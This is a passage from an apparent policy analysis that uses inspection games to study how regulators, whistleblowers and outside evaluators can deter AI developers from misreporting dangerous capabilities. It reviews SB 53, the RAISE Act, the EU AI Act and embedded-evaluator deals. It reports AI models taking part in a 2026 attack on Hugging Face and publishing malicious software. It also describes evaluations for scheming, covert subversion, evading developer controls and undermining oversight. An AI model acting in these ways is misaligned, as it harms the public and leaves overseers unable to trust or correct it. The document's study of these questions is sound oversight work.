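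Von Stengel assumes that an inspector can discover a violation only if it happens during the inspection. But a developer's records outlast the inspection, so next year's inspector could examine this year's logs. A discovered lie could also lead to a search of older reports. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *Experimental study of Compliance and leverage*, describe a laboratory study of tax audits in which a discovered violation could make audits of earlier or later years certain. Such a rule raises F for a developer with several lies in its files.

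A fixed schedule also has a drawback, because inspectors may have to visit one company in a week when the evidence gives them more reason to visit another. Leshem studies this trade-off in *Commitment versus Flexibility*, including games in which the enforcer acts only after seeing the offence. A regulator could commit to a minimum number of random inspections and keep some of its budget for responding to tips and incidents.

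Inspectors can also mistake an honest error for a lie. In the example, a developer caught lying loses 10 in total, because it forfeits the gain of 2 and loses a further 8. If inspectors wrongly condemned an honest developer in 10% of inspections, and it also lost 10 each time, the inspection rate needed to deter lying would rise from 40% to 50%. As with public alarms, deterrence depends on the difference between how often liars and honest developers get the blame. Avenhaus and Okada (1992) find in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* that, under reasonable assumptions, an inspector who announces its procedure can induce compliance even when false alarms are possible.

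### How accurate an inspection must be

An inspection rate cannot exceed 100%, so there is a minimum accuracy below which no rate deters. Lying still pays under constant inspection if

a < g/(F + g) = 2/10 = 0.2.

When inspections have an accuracy between 0.1 and 0.2, the developer in the example lies even though the regulator inspects every report. The regulator keeps inspecting because the harm that inspections prevent is worth more than they cost. Below 0.1, inspections cost more than the harm they prevent, so the regulator stops. If a fine raised F to 18, the minimum accuracy needed to deter lying would fall from 0.2 to 0.1.

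In AI evaluations, how accurately an inspection detects a lie depends heavily on the kind of lie. An inspector can easily catch a false figure by reading the logs, but if the developer made only a weak attempt to elicit the model's capabilities, the logs will match the report. The inspector then has to retest the model with better methods, which costs more and still does not prove intent. If inspections caught 90% of false figures but only 10% of knowingly weak tests, a developer that wanted to mislead would choose weak tests. To deter this, the regulator would need its own skilled testers or detailed rules on elicitation.

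### What California and New York require developers to disclose

The first American state laws on advanced AI focus more on making developers disclose information than on checking it. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its strictest requirements on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Before or when it releases a new model, such a developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It must also send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

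A large developer that releases a new model can therefore no longer stay silent and let readers think it has no result. But it writes the framework that determines which assessments it runs, so it still has wide freedom to choose the tests and the elicitation. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law omits the testing disclosures in SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

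SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". This exception protects developers that make honest mistakes in testing, but it also gives a defence to a developer that tested weakly. Because the statement must be reasonable as well as made in good faith, the state might win without proving what the developer knew, if it could show that no reasonable tester would have relied on such weak testing.

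Developers may redact trade secrets and information whose release would threaten security. They must keep the original for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of information they removed and why. Readers can then see that something is missing, and the original is preserved as evidence for an investigator.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027. It bans materially false or misleading statements in the documents it requires, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*.

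### Who would discover a false report

SB 53 gives no agency the power to test models and sets no inspection schedule. In the game-theoretic model, this leaves q near zero, and the state relies on other people to bring it evidence. New York goes further by creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to evaluate large developers (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). The office can also make rules (Pozza, Scott and White 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*) and enforce some provisions itself (Davis Polk, *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*). If its rules required complete and standardized test records, each inspection could be more accurate and cost less.

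Illinois's SB 315 comes closest to the committed inspector because it requires annual independent audits from 2028, whether or not an official thinks an inspection is worthwhile that year. The accuracy of the audits will depend on what the auditors may see and whether they can run their own tests, since an auditor who only compares documents could catch a false figure but miss a weak test.

In the European Union, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents under Article 91. If the documents are not enough, or if it is investigating systemic risks, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 and request access to the source code. These powers could make inspections much more accurate than tests outsiders run on a public product. The Act does not set how often the Commission must use them, so developers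 have to guess the inspection rate.

### Employees as inspectors

Employees can expose a lie without an inspection. Suppose 20 people know that a report is false. If each independently has a 1.1% chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one does is 20%, which is enough to deter the lie when g = 2 and F = 8. If only three people know, each must have a 7% chance of telling to produce the same deterrent. A company can therefore make a lie less likely to be reported by telling fewer people, though this is hard when a whole team ran the test. Employees' decisions to report may also not be independent, because colleagues share loyalties and fears.

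SB 53 is meant to make each employee more likely to report problems. It forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees for reporting when they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's disclosure rules or poses a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Placing this burden on the company helps employees, who rarely have access to the records that explain a dismissal.

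SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who heard about a false score would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments removed the protection for contractors, who may also see unpublished results. SB 53 protects reports to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to journalists or rival developers. An employee's report can therefore lead to a lawsuit while customers and competitors hear nothing for months.

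Whistleblowers, like inspectors, are better at exposing false figures than at exposing weak tests. A tester whose manager allowed too little time may suspect the manager of trying to keep the score low, but the manager can say that the schedule was tight.

### Fines and the value of a release

SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. It applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, so the largest fine for one false statement is less than a day's revenue. According to the Assembly's analysis, an earlier version allowed $10 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York also cut its maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

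In a larger example, a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion spends $1 billion on computing power for a model and gains $50 million, about a day's revenue, by misreporting. If the fine is its only loss, misreporting stops being profitable when the chance of discovery reaches the gain divided by the fine. The table assumes that each law's maximum fine applies to the false report. The EU figure uses Article 101 of the AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

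| Law | Maximum fine for this developer | Chance of discovery needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| New York RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | No chance is high enough |
| SB 1047 (vetoed), first violation, 10% of computing cost | $100 million | 50% |
| SB 1047 (vetoed), repeat violation, 30% of computing cost | $300 million | 17% |
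| EU AI Act | $600 million | 8% |

A court could count several false statements as separate violations, but California would need more than 50 violations to take away this developer's gain. Tsebelis's argument that fines do not affect lying assumes that a caught offender ends up worse off than an honest one. The state fines alone are too small for that, so a developer that cared only about money would always lie under them.

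Getting caught can hurt a developer more than the fine does. In the earlier repeated game, a patient developer reported honestly without any fine if a lie had at least an 11% chance of ending trust and there were no false alarms. The state's main contribution would be a public judgment that the developer lied, which would be a much clearer signal than a surprising score from an outside tester. Even a case with a $1 million penalty could deter lying if customers and rivals then treated the company differently. This depends on public officials being willing to bring cases, because only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty in California, and New York's act gives private parties no right to sue under it.

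### Incidents that nobody has to report

An accident can reveal that a model has an ability its developer denied, so a duty to report accidents could help expose false reports. SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York allows 72 hours rather than 15 days, and JD Supra suggests that companies may organize their procedures around the 72-hour limit.

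California's definition is narrow. It covers the following events:

- theft of, tampering with or other unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), if this leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
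- a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

The Assembly's analysis says that late amendments limited some categories to events that actually cause harm.

Several serious events of 2026 fit this list poorly. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) describes how about 700 OpenAI agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, and how a Claude model published a malicious software package that 15 computers installed. It mentions no deaths, injuries or damage near $1 billion from either event. The developers would probably have had to report these events only if the models had deceived them and the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, which lawyers could dispute. Both companies disclosed the events anyway. Lemieux and Abouzeid warn that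 their record depends on what organizations chose to disclose, so it cannot show how many similar events stayed private.

A false test report is not an incident under this definition either. If a developer discovered in March that its January score was too low, the incident rules would not require it to tell anyone, although repeating the old score could break the ban on false statements. The 15 days also start only when the developer discovers the incident. Like a duty to publish test results, this gives a developer a reason not to look too closely for problems.

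*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 31, 2026. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses are particularly useful for checking safety reports because they can reveal a dangerous ability before anyone is hurt.

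These laws are too new to have much of an enforcement record. At the start of December 2026, New York's act was not yet in effect, Illinois's audits were more than a year away, and the Commission had held its enforcement powers over general-purpose models for four months. In California, incident reports and employees' reports to the state are exempt from the public records law. Starting January 1, 2027, the state must produce annual anonymized summaries of both. Without these summaries, outsiders who see no news of incidents cannot tell whether none occurred, developers did not report them, or officials are still investigating.

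### A smaller penalty for confessing

As in the repeated game, a lighter penalty for confessing gives a developer a reason to stop lying but weakens the deterrent against the first lie. The inspection game shows how much lighter the penalty can be.

Suppose the regulator has committed to inspecting 60% of reports. A liar then has a 30% chance of being caught and faces a total penalty of 10 if it is, an expected loss of 3. If the charge for confessing is 2.5, it does better to confess. An honest developer still has no reason to lie, because it would gain 2 and then lose either 2.5 by confessing or an expected 3 by staying silent. A charge below 2 would make it profitable to lie and then confess, and a charge above 3 would leave liars with no reason to confess. At an inspection rate of 40%, the expected penalty is exactly 2, so any discount for confessing would make lying profitable.

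A developer that compares these payoffs would not lie, so the discount is for companies where someone lied anyway, perhaps a manager who acted without approval or an executive who expected no inspection. The discount also gets the correct result to the public sooner than a fine several years later would.

SB 53 does not promise a smaller penalty to developers that correct a false statement. Because the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, the Attorney General or a court might treat an early correction leniently, but a developer cannot count on this when deciding whether to confess. A published scale of penalty reductions for corrections would be more useful. It should also waive the penalty when the error was honest, or developers that find a mistake will hesitate to admit it.

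Protecting whistleblowers makes such a discount easier to set. At an inspection rate of 40%, a separate 20% chance that an employee reports the lie raises the chance of discovery from 20% to 36%. The liar's expected penalty rises from 2 to 3.6, so a charge of 3 for confessing would lead liars to confess without making lying profitable.

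## Outside evaluators and control over what they publish

A developer can invite outside evaluators in without waiting for a regulator to send an inspector. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, but the evaluators who worked inside AI companies in 2026 did so by agreement with those companies. Outside evaluators can make lies much easier to detect, since they may see the logs and rerun the tests. But an evaluator is also a player with its own payoffs, which depend on who chooses it, who pays it, what it sees, what it may publish and what it loses by being wrong.

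### What an evaluator risks by telling the truth

Suppose an evaluator earns a profit of 1 per cycle from a developer. At a discount factor of δ = 0.9, its future work for that developer is worth 9. The evaluator finds that a model is over a danger threshold, although the developer has reported "below". If the evaluator publishes its finding, the developer will replace it with probability 0.4, an expected loss of 3.6. If it endorses the developer's report and is later shown to be wrong, it will lose 20 because other clients leave. The evaluator therefore does better by telling the truth if the chance of exposure is more than 3.6/20, or 18%.

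| What follows an adverse finding | Expected loss from publishing it | Chance of exposure needed for honesty |
|---|---|---|
| The developer replaces the evaluator 40% of the time | 3.6 | 18% |
| The developer always replaces it | 9 | 45% |
| Two similar developers also stop hiring it | 27 | No chance is high enough |
| Someone else assigns the work, whatever the evaluator found before | 0 | Any chance above zero |

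An evaluator may risk losing access rather than money. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can probably do without any one developer's fee, but it still needs access to developers' unreleased models and internal records.

METR has been frank about how this affects its work. In a pilot in February and March 2026, it assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without their developers' knowledge. The companies had no right to approve the public report. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says the need for good working relationships influenced the pilot's design and some of METR's judgments. METR let companies leave the pilot without public notice and objected only to redactions it considered fairly important. It sometimes left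 out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and it presumably had little to gain from these admissions.

An evaluator that goes easy on a client is also unlikely to be exposed, because its leniency is as hard to tell from an honest error as a developer's lie is.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Economists have tested what happens when auditors stop depending on the companies they audit. Gujarat, a state in western India, requires many polluting factories to hire an outside auditor every year. The factory normally chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that changed this arrangement for 233 randomly selected factories out of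 473. The other 240 kept the old system.

For two years, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to the 233 factories and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians also back-checked the auditors' work by repeating some of their measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. In terms of the example above, random assignment and central payment removed the auditor's loss from reporting an adverse finding, and back-checks raised the chance that a false report would be exposed.

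Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke, when 59% did. Many of the reported readings were just under the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. The factories they audited then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts among the heaviest polluters. Because the researchers made the changes together, nobody knows how much each change contributed.

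The experiment is strong evidence that auditors slant their findings when the audited company chooses and pays them, and AI evaluators have at least as much reason to do so. The remedy is harder to copy for AI. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and a pool of auditors who could all take the same measurements, whereas AI has a handful of leading developers and few groups able to test their models well. Random assignment changes nothing if only one group can run a serious biology test.

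Back-checks would also be less conclusive. A technician can measure smoke from the same chimney with the same kind of instrument, but a second tester of an AI model may get a higher score just by using better elicitation. If another group rechecked 20% of evaluations and detected half of the knowingly weak ones among them, each weak evaluation would have a 10% chance of exposure. That is too low to deter evaluators when the developer replaces critical ones 40% of the time, though it would be enough if the developer had no say in who got the work. The factories also answered to a regulator that could punish them. In 2026, no such body assigned evaluators to AI developers or paid the evaluators from a common fund.

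### How a veto undoes an outside test

An honest evaluator is of little use to readers if the developer can stop it from publishing. Suppose 30% of models are dangerous, and each evaluator misses the danger in a dangerous model 37% of the time, independently of the others, but never finds danger in a safe one. A developer could hire three evaluators and release only one clean report.

| What readers see | Chance that the model is dangerous |
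|---|---|
| One evaluator's clean report, which it would have published in any case | 14% |
| Three clean reports from three evaluators who all had to publish | 2% |
| One clean report, after the developer could block any of three | 24% |

The clean report is true in all of these cases. But a dangerous model has a 75% chance of getting at least one clean result from three evaluators, so with a veto the extra tests make the published report less informative. Readers who don't know about the other two evaluators will estimate a 14% chance that the model is dangerous, when the actual chance is 24%.

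A veto also removes the threat of exposure that keeps rivals honest. Suppose an evaluator detects half of all misreports and wrongly contradicts 5% of honest reports, and that the first published contradiction ends trust between two developers. With the payoffs used earlier and δ = 0.9, developers do better by reporting honestly only if the evaluator publishes at least 28% of its adverse findings. A developer with a full veto would block them all, leaving its rival no better informed than if nobody had tested the model.

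A developer gains little from vetoing a report if readers know that the test took place, because they will suspect the worst when no report appears. Early contracts gave readers little chance to draw that inference. METR clarified that nobody should regard its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as an audit, because confidentiality agreements gave it no right to disclose its findings outside the companies. Readers can also miss a company's silent withdrawal. METR's 2026 pilot report shows which four companies stayed in, but not whether a fifth left. If the developer announces the evaluator, the subject and the expected date before testing begins, readers can tell when a report is missing.

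### When the tester is a rival

A competitor seems unlikely to go easy on a developer, and it has the skills to test advanced models. In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to test each other's public models with their own in-house evaluations. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the safeguards outside the models were switched off for the exercise. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for tendencies such as flattering users, preserving themselves and helping people misuse them, and for the ability to undermine safety tests and human oversight. Both companies published their findings on August 27.

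According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned with safety goals than its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated requests to plan terrorist attacks and design biological weapons. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were good at following complex instructions but more vulnerable to certain jailbreaks than its own models. In tests of whether models make things up, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. Both companies warned that the test situations were artificial, and Anthropic said its set-up might have disadvantaged OpenAI's models in tasks using external tools.

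This exercise was quite different from checking a report on dangerous capabilities. It mostly measured what models were inclined to do, and a model that agrees to design a weapon may give advice that doesn't work. The models were already on sale, so no release depended on the results. Neither company was trying to reproduce a figure the other had published. To check Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 is under its CB-2 threshold, OpenAI would need a version without the biological safeguards, specialists in biology, and Anthropic's test records.

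A rival's motive to find fault affects how readers should interpret its results. In the following example, 30% of models are dangerous. The rival searches hard for problems and sometimes exaggerates them, while a second evaluator needs the developer's goodwill and criticizes only when nearly certain.

| | Rival | Evaluator that needs goodwill |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a fault if the model is dangerous | 80% | 40% |
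| Reports a fault if the model is safe | 30% | 2% |
| Chance of danger after a reported fault | 53% | 90% |
| Chance of danger after a clean report | 11% | 21% |

A clean report from the rival is therefore more reassuring than one from the friendly evaluator, but a complaint from the rival is less convincing. The rival can make it more convincing by publishing the prompts and settings so that others can repeat the test. Anthropic's finding about o3 is good evidence because it compared a competitor's model favorably with its own.

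Mutual testing can also weaken the motive to find fault. If Anthropic expects OpenAI to respond to a harsh report with one of its own, both may do better by being gentle, and repeated dealings would then encourage leniency instead of honesty. The 2025 reports were too critical to suggest such leniency, though readers can't know what either company left out. Testing unreleased models would raise another problem, because each company would learn how far ahead or behind it was.

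Developers can still gain much from comparing methods. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic argued that there are too many possible test scenarios for any single research team to explore. Two developers could therefore exchange tests and each run the other's on its own models. This would reveal less to a competitor, but each developer would again have to trust the other's account of the results.

### Embedded evaluators in the autumn of 2026

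After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to accept embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. According to Reuters, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that these evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

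Anthropic first chose Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic would pay for the work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture had announced a joint business group in December 2025. In the earlier example, the evaluator's future work was worth 9. A wider partnership gives the evaluator more to lose by publishing bad news, even if no one at Anthropic threatens to end the partnership. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to embedded evaluators having other significant business with the companies they assess. They also asked for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter.

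By October, Anthropic and OpenAI were arguing with the evaluators over publication. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as October 5, both companies wanted strict editorial control. One source said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by October 8. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted the right to redact confidential information, but not to approve the full text.

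On October 15, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR has the highest of three levels of access and may publish without approval. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that evaluators at the middle level may also publish without approval, while those at the lowest, including SecureBio's biology testers, need Anthropic's permission.

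So Anthropic can still veto what is published by SecureBio, one of the groups that test the kind of capability that safety thresholds cover. Anthropic may have a good reason for this, because biology results can contain hazardous details. But a rival that wants to know whether Claude can help make a weapon will learn less when SecureBio publishes nothing than when METR publishes nothing.

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups. Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and METR will examine misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers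 but also publish what it learns. In the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work.

The assessments concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. None has the stated purpose of checking whether OpenAI correctly placed a model below a biological or cyber threshold. They may still produce relevant evidence, because a tester who sees training records can notice abilities that a final test missed.

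Publication terms differ a good deal between the arrangements. For comparison, the first row shows an earlier trial in which METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from July 21 to August 11. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* gives the trial's terms.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator may publish | What the company may remove | May the evaluator discuss removals? |
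|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer | A broad summary of a 61-page report | Sensitive information | Not independently |
| METR at Anthropic, October | Its own assessments, without approval | Customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture | Yes, including whether they were justified |
| Apollo at OpenAI, November | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limits | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion | Yes, including how they affect the conclusions |

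OpenAI is not allowed to remove a finding from Apollo's reports just because it is unfavorable. This is better than giving OpenAI a veto, but Apollo may still have to publish a conclusion without the evidence that would persuade a skeptical reader.

Many researchers complained that OpenAI had promised more. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups. Mowshowitz welcomes the program because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but says it does not meet the pledge of employee-level access.

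### Testing one claim at a time

Apollo's six researchers will spend four months assessing four claims, in two stages:

- Training did not reward models for subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Their reasoning would reveal it if they did.

Each report must state its methods and limits, including the questions that Apollo could not assess. An evaluator can support or reject a definite claim, but after a general visit it might only remark that the company takes safety seriously.

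The claims cover more than the finished model because, as Apollo Research argues, testing the final version will not be enough to assess scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. A third party should therefore also examine training data, reward signals, intermediate versions and the developer's response to warning signs. For dangerous capabilities, the third party could use the same records to check whether an earlier version scored higher, or whether staff stopped a test as soon as the score began to rise.

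This approach is weak because everyone knows in advance which claims the evaluator will check. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. If a system card made 20 claims and the evaluator had agreed in advance which four to check, the developer could safely mislead readers about the other 16. If the evaluator instead picked four at random after publication, and a check always exposed a lie, each false claim would have a 20% chance of being discovered. That is exactly enough to make lying unprofitable, given the gain of 2 and the loss of 8 in the inspection example. However, the developer would have to keep evidence ready for every claim, and some claims would need far more than four months of work.

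### Employees who talk to evaluators

An evaluator who can read every file may still need someone to explain which files matter. At OpenAI, Apollo may speak freely only with employees the company has approved. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any other employee who approaches its team, though it can ask OpenAI to approve more people. It may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

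A dispute that began around the start of October shows why these rules matter. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI actually dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

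Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organizations, and he denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Wang said the stated reason for her firing was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT staff to remove her access.

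OpenAI denies punishing the researchers for raising concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. OpenAI told NPR that each researcher had broken the rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said it generally keeps employment matters private. METR declined to comment, and the public record does not show who is right.

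The dismissals may discourage other employees even if OpenAI was right, because its staff cannot tell from these accounts what would get them fired. In the earlier example, 20 employees together had a 20% chance of exposing a lie. If uncertainty about the rules halved each employee's chance of reporting it, the combined chance would fall to about 10%. The three researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups, and the company said it strongly agreed with their letter's recommendations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, points out that the company would have said this whether or not it was sincere. Written rules would be better evidence of sincerity, especially if employees then relied on them without being fired.

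### The case for redaction

Developers have good reasons to keep some findings private. An evaluator who has seen one company's training methods could reveal them to a competitor, even unintentionally, and METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies have discussed having staff observe embedded teams and barring an evaluator from working at two developers at once. The second rule would protect secrets, but it would also prevent the same people from applying the same standard to both companies, which is what a rival would most want.

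Evaluators can also be hacked. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

Trade secrets can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a risk, a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters. Suppose 30 of 100 evaluations contain an adverse finding, and genuine secrets require redactions in 20 reports, spread evenly across those with and without adverse findings. Developers also use redaction to hide half of the remaining adverse findings. Of the 32 redacted reports, 18 then contain an adverse finding.

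If the reports don't show where material was redacted, 88 of the 100 look clean, but one in five of those hides a problem. If they do, readers can fully trust the 56 clean reports with no redactions and treat the other 32 with suspicion. Marking redactions reveals very little secret information, but it harms the 14 developers who had only secrets to hide. They would benefit from an evaluator who could state that the redactions didn't change the conclusion.

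METR (2026) received the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work, and judged the scope of the redactions and Anthropic's reasons for them. In a report on the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. To rely on their assurance about OpenAI's removals, a reader has to believe that they would still have objected to a serious omission despite this concern.

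### What a rival needs to find in the report

A rival could easily mistake an evaluator's access for evidence, the error named in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). An evaluator may have a laptop, a desk and a badge and still not have seen what it needed. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI on the Hugging Face investigation but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after noticing gaps in the data. If they had left after two days, they could truthfully have reported that OpenAI had given them access to its records, even though they had not seen the more complete set.

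A rival deciding how far to rely on an evaluator's report would need it to state at least the following:

- **The claim.** It should name the exact statement under test, the model version and the dates, since a clean result for one version may not hold for the next.
- **The relationship.** It should say who chose and paid the evaluator, what other business they do together and who can end the work. Apollo Research excludes staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, which helps with personal conflicts but not with the organization's own need for access.
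- **The evidence.** It should list what the evaluator asked for, what it received and what the developer refused. METR (2025) set out the public evidence for an earlier Anthropic report by category, including capability tests and the observed behavior of released models.
- **The method.** It should give the tools, time and safeguards in place during the tests, and say whether the evaluator ran its own tests or read the developer's results.
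- **Control over the text.** It should say whether the developer could have blocked the report, what it removed and what the evaluator changed after reading its comments.
- **Other evaluations.** It should say whether the developer hired anyone else to test the same claim, because one clean report means less if others stayed in a drawer.

Readers may be unable to check a report's claims even when nothing in it is redacted. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February risk report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on but relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability. METR saw additional material, got answers to more than two dozen questions and tried to mark where its conclusions drew on evidence that the public could not see. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not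 adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. A rival could use that verdict without seeing the private evidence, because it came from a skilled reader who had seen some of it.

An evaluator's report of finding nothing is harder to use because its value depends on how often the evaluator would have missed the danger. If 30% of models are dangerous, a clean report leaves a 4% chance of danger when the evaluator misses one dangerous model in ten, but 26% when it misses eight in ten. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulation should make developers state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations. These include the assumptions that the testers considered every serious threat, that the test tasks resemble the real danger, and that elicitation was adequate. The paper also argues that many of these assumptions cannot yet be well justified. An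 evaluator could roughly estimate its miss rate by practicing on models in which someone else had hidden a known ability. If it has no such estimate, it should tell the rival that too.

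## Agreements between rivals to disclose and to hold back

A developer that lets in an outside evaluator gives its rivals information and may get none in return. Rivals could avoid this by agreeing that each reveals its results only if the other does. They could also agree to hold back together if the results are alarming. Either agreement requires binding promises and some way to confirm what the other side says.

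### Revealing a result only if the rival does

Suppose each of two rival developers gains 2 from learning the other's test results and loses 1.5 when the other learns its results. If one publishes unconditionally, it loses 1.5 and the other can stay silent. If both disclose, each ends up 0.5 better off than if neither had.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) shows what players could achieve if they could bind themselves to such terms. Each player submits a commitment device, a rule that fixes what the player will do and to whom it will disclose its private information. The rule can depend on the other players' devices. Under a typical device, a player would disclose its information to any player with a matching device and carry out an agreed plan if all the devices match. It would disclose nothing to a player whose device differs, and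 would punish that player.

A simpler version without private information shows why this works even if the players meet only once. In the two-developer game, each developer could hand in a program that reports honestly if the other program is identical and misreports otherwise. If both do so, each gets 3. If A hands in anything else, B's program misreports and A gets at most 1, so A has no reason to switch. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes programs of this kind, as well as a more flexible one that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate, even if the two are written differently.

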